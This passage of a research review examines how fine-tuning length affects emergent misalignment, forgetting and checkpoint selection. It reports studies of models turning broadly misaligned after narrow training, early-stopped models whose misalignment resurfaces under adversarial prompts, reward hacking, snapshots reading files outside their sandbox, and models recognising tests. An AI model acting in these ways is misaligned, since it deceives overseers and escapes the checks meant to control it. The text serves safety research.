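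In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also experimented with bad advice, and found that misalignment rose as the training loss fell in most of the combinations of model and dataset they examined. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which raised and lowered the rate repeatedly, to look for a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but produced less misalignment. No run clearly did so, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they enlarged the evaluation.

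Misalignment can also appear within the first epoch. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports average misalignment rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model of 31.9% after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. The evaluation was narrow, so these rates may partly reflect the trained behaviour itself. But stopping after the first epoch would have left almost all of the misalignment in place.

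Small models can also become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on code caused consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, and its severity rose with model size. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and saw no clear relation between misalignment and size. Their most affected model had 14 billion parameters, which shows that other data can badly affect a small model. Their largest model had 70 billion, so they did not test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the strongest effects.

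### How safe is a "safe" checkpoint?

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its difference from the secure control is not statistically significant, so a noisy measurement can make a harmful checkpoint look safe. For example, with one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended training 1.34 points below its control, a larger gap than Qwen3-235B had in either of its runs. The run still counted as unaffected because the measurement was too noisy for the gap to be significant.

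Searching for the latest safe checkpoint makes this problem worse. Suppose a model is misaligned at each of its last four checkpoints, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one checkpoint passes by luck, and the search will then select a misaligned one. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same measure to choose checkpoints and to report success. Choosing checkpoints with half of the prompts and testing them with the other half would give a fairer estimate.

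This matters most for gradual or small effects. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run that Schreiber and Goldstein plot, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The evidence across models is thinner. The seven runs come from five models in three families, and two of those models are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Schreiber and Goldstein write that early stopping works across all four families they tested, but insecure code never made models from the fourth family, GPT-OSS, broadly misaligned. In the code experiments, the GPT-OSS models support the claim only through the truthfulness results.

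The scores also depend on the judge. On a sample of 100 completions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly identical scores when it graded them again, but it differed from GPT-4.1-mini by an average of 2.27 points out of 10. A judge that is always too strict affects the secure and insecure versions alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score. Still, Schreiber and Goldstein did not use a second judge to repeat the comparison for each model.

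The choice of questions can also change whether a model appears misaligned. Averaged over the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it made the models more discriminatory, by 18% of the largest possible increase.

Finally, "safe" means no worse than a model trained on secure code, a weaker standard than matching the original model. Without any special instructions, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code gave misaligned completions 22% of the time. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken alignment, and this definition excludes that damage.

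### A steady change can look like a late one

Even with perfect measurements, seeing one behaviour appear before another would not show that they have separate causes. Suppose training makes the model more willing to give bad answers of every kind, and each step multiplies the odds of both insecure code and harmful answers by the same factor, say 1.22. If insecure code starts out much more common, it will become visible first, even though the same change drives both.

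| Step | Insecure code | Share of the task learned | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 45% | 39% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 86% | 84% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 98% | 98% | 4% |
| 40 | 99.7% | 100% | 22% |

At step 20, a test with 720 completions would include about four harmful ones, which might not differ significantly from the control. The model would seem to master the task first and become misaligned afterwards, even though both behaviours grew at the same rate from the first step. The result would be closer to the medical pattern if harmful answers started at 1% instead, because they would reach 7% by step 10, with most of the task still to learn.

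Stopping at step 20 would still be worthwhile in this example, since the model would rarely do harm in ordinary use. But its odds of a harmful answer would already be 53 times as high as at the start. An adversarial prompt that multiplied those odds by 100 would get harmful answers 35% of the time, compared with 1% from the original model.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested for this kind of hidden change by giving early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. The table shows the share of misaligned completions under one such instruction for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the range across three instructions for Qwen3-235B.

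| Version | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure code | 36% | 21–27% |
| Stopped early on insecure code | 45% | 43–48% |
| Fully trained on insecure code | 74% | 52–53% |

The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B looked safe under normal conditions, but under pressure it behaved much more like the fully trained model than like the control. The early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the control, and it was misaligned less often than the control under instructions that mentioned code. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

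Other remedies can have the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. All three could produce models that passed standard evaluations but became misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. The paper did not test early stopping.

There is also more direct evidence that the change can begin before it shows in a model's answers. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a pattern of activity inside the model sometimes revealed misalignment before sampled answers did. Nadaf studied the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He calculated how the step changed the probability of given misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, rather than sampling answers. The first step on insecure code favoured the misaligned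 answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. The prompts most affected by the first step also tended to be those on which the model had moved furthest by step 375, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

Nadaf shows that fine-tuning moves these probabilities from the start, but not that the specific harm of insecure code begins then. The difference between the two kinds of code was only about 7% of the shift they had in common, and a step on ordinary chat data shifted probability toward misaligned answers more than a step on insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version.

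### Why would the broad change come later?

Researchers have mostly tried to explain why misalignment spreads rather than why it sometimes appears late. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces the spread to a "misaligned persona". Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into simpler features, the researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, training on bad code strengthens a general persona that also gives bad answers outside coding.

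A related argument is that a model can learn to be harmful in general much more easily than it can learn to write insecure code only when asked for code. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others that shows this. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes the argument that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss.

This explanation alone predicts the wrong order. If general harmfulness were the easier way to learn the task, it should appear while the model is learning the task, as untruthfulness did in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Explaining a delay requires another factor, such as the low starting odds in the example above or resistance from the model's earlier safety training.

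The medical results are easier to explain. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most open-ended questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. In the same study, changing a dataset's format while keeping its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

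Their results are also evidence against the idea that every bad dataset strengthens the same persona. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. A stopping point that works for insecure code may therefore be a poor guide to when to stop training on advice, even with the same model.

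### Longer training can get around a constraint

If the misaligned features are known, a developer could try to hold them in place during training instead of stopping early. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared the original model with a misaligned version and selected 20 features that could both cause misalignment and reverse it. Then they added a penalty to the usual loss. For features that rise with misalignment, it has the form

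$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{start}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, $z_k^{\text{start}}$ is its activity in the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Features that fall with misalignment get the same penalty with the sign reversed. The model can still change in every other way.

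The penalty worked well over one epoch of training. Without it, a model trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated prompts. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Across six kinds of training data, a penalty between these two strengths removed 93% of the misalignment on average.

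Misalignment gradually returned with more epochs, even under strong penalties. The penalty acted on layer 20 of 32, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether later layers had learned to undo its effect, but misalignment returned even when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the fine-tuned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's during generation. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, in features the penalty did not cover. A new search found some of these features, and penalizing them as well kept misalignment lower.

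This is the clearest evidence that training length itself matters, because only the number of epochs changed while the data and the penalty stayed the same. The model did not learn another way to produce the same behaviour in one epoch, but it did over several. A defence tested for one epoch may therefore fail in a longer run. Without the penalty, the model was already badly misaligned after one epoch, so the experiment does not show that misalignment begins only after the task is learned.

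### Hallucination as an early warning

Some kinds of bad behaviour may appear before others, which could give developers time to stop training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on flawed medical and mathematical answers. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and a judge model scored each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination (invented facts) and for malice.

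Park and colleagues report that hallucination rose from the second step in the medical runs and preceded malicious behaviour by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or about 40 steps. They also put the onset of malice at steps 14 to 16, so the 40-step lead can't be the gap between the first signs of each. It may describe the gap between the two curves at a later stage. A developer who wants to stop before any malice appears has closer to a dozen steps of warning, all in the first 4% of the run.

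Hallucination rising before malice makes sense because the medical data consist of false or harmful advice. A model that invents medical facts is largely doing what it learned from the examples, so the early rise in hallucination partly reflects learning the task. Park and colleagues suggest that malice takes longer because the model must overcome its safety training, whereas pretraining has already exposed it to many false claims. They did not test this explanation or try stopping a run when hallucination rose.

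In mathematics, the warning would have been a false alarm, because hallucination scores climbed above 60 while malice stayed below 1. Five of Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs lost both alignment and truthfulness, which raises a further doubt.

| Model | Seed | Last step before misalignment | Last step before untruthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 8 |
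| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 32 |

Truthfulness gave an earlier warning in only one of the five runs. A developer who had monitored only truthfulness would have stopped three of them too late, although TruthfulQA measures something different from invented medical facts and the checkpoints were further apart.

A sudden change in the weights would be a more convenient signal, because a developer could detect it without sampling any answers. Earlier work reported such a change at the point where misalignment sets in. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in *An Emergent Mirage* while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In the first phase, the direction of the weight updates turned sharply around step 200. It did not do so in the later phases, even though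 the model's behaviour changed again. Rao and colleagues conclude that these internal signs do not consistently track misalignment.

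## What abilities are lost as fine-tuning continues?

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this forgetting, and they usually measure it as the drop in score on tasks outside the training data. When the purpose of the training is alignment, the drop is known as the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

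where $\Phi$ is the score on a general set of tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the weights after safety training.

RLHF can raise test scores as well as lower them. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), it made InstructGPT worse on some public language tests, and mixing pretraining updates into the run greatly reduced the losses. In another family of models, RLHF lowered scores below about 10 billion parameters but raised them at 13 and 52 billion. Alignment also has harms that test scores don't measure. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists less varied output and poorer calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

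### How training on one task disturbs others

Because all tasks share the same weights, an update for one changes the model's answers on others. The harm to an old task depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. If the old task's loss is quadratic, as in the theory of early stopping, and the starting weights minimize it, moving a distance $d$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by $\lambda d^2/2$. Moving 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 therefore raises the loss by 0.5, while moving ten times as far along a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by only 0.005. *TSRL* (2026), which relies on a similar approximation, concludes that training should avoid directions in which the old task's loss curves sharply.

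*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, for a simple classifier, that supervised training on correct examples can still change the weights in a way that harms performance on earlier tasks. The training also fits the style of the correct answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on those tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness gives all correct styles the same reward, so it avoids this problem in the classifier.

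### Reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each language task, they trained dozens of models with different settings. The reinforcement learning runs used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty.

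The language models were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following. At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than SFT models did. Their benchmark scores hardly changed as they improved on the new task, while the SFT models' scores kept falling. When the new task was mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores.

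To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For each possible predictor, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic fit explained.

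| Change caused by fine-tuning | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by its estimated importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Total weight change | 0.34 |

The KL divergences come only from prompts for the new task, so a developer could track them without data from the old tasks. For the language models, the best measure had an $R^2$ of 0.71. The weak result for importance-weighted weight change is a reason for caution about the quadratic formula above, because that measure is close to the quantity that should matter under the formula.

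### Why learning from its own samples keeps a model close

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, which means the model learns from responses it has just written, while SFT usually uses responses from another source. Suppose a model answers a question with A 36% of the time, B 24% and C 40%, and only A and B are correct. Any policy that answers only with A or B is always right, but these policies differ in how far they are from the starting model.

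| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Keeps the ratio of A to B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always answers B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.43 |

If the model samples its own answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest, it moves towards the 60/40 policy, which is the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from the original model. SFT on demonstrations that happen to use B moves the model almost three times as far without making it more accurate than the 60/40 policy.

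Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a success-or-failure reward converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always succeed. The proof assumes a family of policies with a convenient mathematical form that neural networks don't generally have, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real run will converge this way.

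An experiment on the digit task supports the explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would change the network least and used them for SFT. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. The final policy therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to reach it.

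Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better because it learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, an on-policy method that used only correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO. An offline method that used both correct and incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

### A weaker link in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data but found a weaker connection with KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. After each run they tested the model on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety benchmarks.

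Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line would therefore explain about 27% of the variation, although this is not strictly comparable with the 71% from a quadratic fit. These results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training task | Method | KL divergence | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
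| General knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 points |
| Instruction following | SFT on a larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 points |

Response length may explain some of this mismatch, since a task with longer answers will have larger divergences if they are totals over whole responses. But it can't explain the two general-knowledge runs, where the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Chen and colleagues published six such comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, and in four of them the run with the larger divergence forgot less. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting every time. KL divergence thus separated on-policy from offline training well but ranked the offline runs poorly.

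*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reported mixed results. Larger divergences were associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each correlation was based on only six measurements.

A likely reason is that forgetting depends on how the model's answers to old prompts change, while these studies measured how its answers to new prompts change. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on an old task limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. A penalty on the new task's prompts protects the old task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

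### Do steps or distance matter?

Models trained for the same number of epochs can forget very different amounts. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions for two epochs, using either SFT or GRPO. SFT improved its score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO improved its score by 14.6 points and did not lower its average on the other tasks. In another experiment, they ran SFT on fresh samples drawn from the model at the start of each epoch until it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT, and the model forgot little or nothing.

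The number of steps is therefore a proxy for how far the model has drifted only within one recipe. *FOREVER* (2026) proposes measuring time by the size of the weight updates instead. This corrects for the learning rate, but total weight change was the worst predictor in the table from Shenfeld and colleagues, so update size is a doubtful way to compare different methods.

How much a model forgets during a longer run also depends on what the training objective rewards. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a policy as a mixture of old and new behaviour. If SFT uses only new examples, its optimum gives the old behaviour no probability, so every step towards that optimum loses some of the old behaviour. If a tenth of the examples show the old behaviour, the optimum gives it a tenth of the probability. Reinforcement learning towards a target that includes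 the old behaviour barely disturbs it, provided the two behaviours are far enough apart. However, in simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

A longer run can cause less forgetting than a shorter one if its learning rate is lower, as Joshi and colleagues found. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates needed proportionally more steps and caused less forgetting, up to a point of diminishing returns. In Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, a learning rate a tenth as large also reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task even after ten epochs.

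### Suppressed first, erased later

A model that scores lower on a test of an ability may still have that ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the omitted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and used them to predict what came next.

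The two kinds of loss depend on the learning rate $\eta$ in different ways. With Adam, whose steps are roughly of size $\eta$, a steady push moves a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but random pushes partly cancel and move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for steady pushes and $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. Luo and colleagues found that the time until the models stopped using the deleted rules scaled as $1/\eta$, while the time until they could no longer interpret those rules scaled as $1/\eta^2$.

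Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time needed to change behaviour but quadruples the time before the underlying ability decays. A run with half the learning rate and twice the steps changes behaviour just as much but goes only half as far towards erasing that ability. This may partly explain why Rofin and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues, and Marek and colleagues saw less forgetting with smaller steps.

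To test whether random drift caused the decay, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing against a deleted rule once the rule became rare. The ability to interpret the rules decayed just as fast as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed or prevented the decay.

A similar sequence occurred in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. Before the deterioration, the model recovered its French almost immediately when French text returned to the training data. Afterwards, it relearned the language much less well. In Qwen coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this gap between losing the output and losing the internal representation appeared only in some cases.

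Some large losses may thus be reversible. After two epochs of SFT on Countdown, the Llama model that Chen and colleagues tested won 0% of chat comparisons against GPT-4, down from 41.6%. It may only have learned to treat every prompt as an arithmetic puzzle, though they did not test whether its chat ability could be recovered. Reversibility is a drawback in safety training, because a short run may hide an unwanted ability without removing it.

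### Longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

The same fine-tuning can do more damage to one model than to another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of instruction tuning to checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science-question benchmark. It performed only as well as a model pretrained on half as much text.

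These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so they also differed in their last learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this problem by pretraining models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged it, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate could offset the added sensitivity, but sometimes the model then learned less.

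Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Each pattern lowers the loss, but it also gives noise another way to do harm. With noise of size $\gamma$ in a network of width $d$, learning a pattern of strength $\sigma_n$ changes the loss after the noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, any pattern weaker than 0.5 makes the disturbed model worse. Late pretraining adds mostly weak patterns, so beyond some point more pretraining improves the original model but harms the fine-tuned one.

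Marek and colleagues instead suggest that a small model trained for very long runs out of capacity and must overwrite old knowledge to store anything new. Both explanations fit the results of Springer and colleagues, who saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1B model.

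### Forgetting late in a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting if the run is long enough. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to fix bugs in software projects. Whenever a model solved a task in all eight attempts, the study removed that task from the model's training data. It later tested the checkpoints from steps 350 and 500 on 900 of the tasks each model had mastered by step 350.

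| Source of the tasks | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The smaller model lost at least ten points of reward on each set. Part of the loss came from output format errors, as invalid or cut-off responses, which score −1, became about ten times as common. On the R2E-Gym tasks, these errors could account for at most four of the ten points.

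The training reward hid the decline because it counted every removed task as still solved. On a separate benchmark, the 4B model's score peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and fell 8.6 points by step 450, while the adjusted reward fell by only 3.4% of its value.

The 9B model in the table used the same data and settings and had mastered a similar share of the tasks, yet it forgot almost nothing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the 4B model lacked the capacity to retain a growing set of solved tasks while learning the remaining hard ones. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. However, Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off in SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so greater size does not always help. Their reinforcement learning runs on language models lasted only one epoch, which may have been too short for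 the kind of forgetting that Liu and colleagues found.

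## How can one tell when to stop?

Measuring true quality at every step is impractical. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so 20 checkpoints would need 50,000. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model misbehaves in 1 response out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Between these measurements, developers rely on signals that are easier to collect.

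| Signal | Cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Very low | Memorization of the training examples | Changes in the responses the model writes itself |
| Proxy reward | Very low | Failure to learn, or a sudden collapse | Overoptimization and reward hacking |
| KL divergence | Low | Drift from the starting model | Whether the drift is good or bad |
| Human or stronger-model judgement | High | A fall in quality on the tested prompts | Rare failures, and flaws that the judge also overlooks |
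| Behavioural tests | High | Known kinds of misbehaviour | Unknown kinds, and behaviour that changes under test |

### Held-out loss

Held-out loss is a poor guide to the best DPO checkpoint, and it can mislead in SFT too. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned agents on example solutions and logged the validation loss of 11 runs. In 10 of them the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the best checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the agents' success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points.

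*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite. Among runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, those with lower validation loss tended to have higher judged quality, with rank correlations of −0.38 to −0.88. The two results are compatible because this study compared separate runs, while the agent study compared checkpoints within each run. A run with a badly chosen learning rate will probably have a higher loss and worse answers. Within one run, the loss can rise while the answers improve, as happened with InstructGPT.

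The choice of held-out data also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports how often validation loss ranked models in the same order as a set of benchmarks during pretraining. Agreement was 42% when loss was measured on held-out training documents, but 87% to 94% on specially selected validation sets. Part of that improvement is circular, since the code data was selected for its agreement with programming benchmarks. A developer who uses this method should test the chosen validation set on runs that weren't used to choose it.

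### Proxy reward and KL divergence

A rising proxy reward is most trustworthy while the policy is close to its starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains overoptimization as the result of the policy drifting away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Developers should therefore read the reward together with the KL divergence. A high reward score is weaker evidence of quality at a divergence of 20 nats, although that divergence is not bad in itself. The size of the preference dataset is useful only for rescaling a KL budget that worked before.

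Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tried to get more information from the training log. Their method finds the problems on which the model was least confident during the last few steps, then scores the checkpoint by its average reward on those problems alone. They trained three models of up to a billion parameters on school mathematics, saved ten checkpoints per run, and tested the selected checkpoints on 500 harder problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over three seeds.

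| How the checkpoint was chosen | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 19.7% | 75.4% | 18.5% |
| Highest validation reward | 21.5% | 75.4% | 18.2% |
| Last checkpoint | 21.0% | 75.1% | 17.5% |
| Highest reward on uncertain problems | 20.3% | 75.4% | 20.2% |

No rule consistently performed best. These problems also have known answers, so the experiment tested how well the models generalized to harder mathematics, not whether the method can detect a policy exploiting a flawed reward model.

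### Periodic judgement

Fresh judgements of the policy's responses are the most direct way to detect falling quality. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed ending the run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper compared this rule in a simulator with two others that need fewer resources. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. The other runs kept improving.

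| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed point in the run | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| After two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The ranking is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues trained no real models, so the figures depend on the curves they built into the simulator. In the simulations, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%, because most runs were nearly over before the score could fall twice.

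Two falls in a row are weak evidence of a real decline when the scores are noisy. If quality has levelled off and the errors in the scores are independent, any three consecutive scores have a 1 in 6 chance of falling twice. A rule that stops after two falls in a row would therefore end 52% of such runs within six evaluations and 77% within ten. This does little harm if quality has levelled off for good, but the rule could also stop a run that is still improving slowly. It is safer to compare each new checkpoint with the best one so far on the same prompts, and to count only falls larger than the measurement error.

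The judge can also be unreliable. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, warns that when a model's evaluators belong to the same model family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a high reward score against held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

### Behavioural tests at checkpoints

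Tests during training can reveal a problem in time to fix its source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports tests of snapshots taken throughout post-training. Researchers found that some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related reward hacking had spread to environments outside the training set. They removed the faulty environments from future runs.

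The internal tests missed other problems. An outside partner found final and near-final snapshots reading files outside their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated tests have limited coverage of very long tasks and situations with several AI agents.

Developers can also inspect the training episodes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits of what its agents did during reinforcement learning, with the reward for confirmed hacks set to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run, but that figure leaves out any hacks that fooled the grader. Forecasts of when hacking will begin, such as those of Deng and colleagues, can help developers decide when to look more closely.

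A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. If a model gets better at recognizing tests during training, its test results could improve between checkpoints even if its behaviour in real use does not.

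### A stopping rule with a guarantee

All the expensive signals require someone to evaluate true quality. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that instead uses only the proxy reward, the distance the policy has moved, and a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

The rule treats each policy as a point in space. Its coordinates record how often the policy takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later steps counting for less:

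$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

This is the policy's occupancy measure, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the measure's coordinates, $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$. For any given reward function, expected reward therefore increases fastest in the same direction everywhere. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

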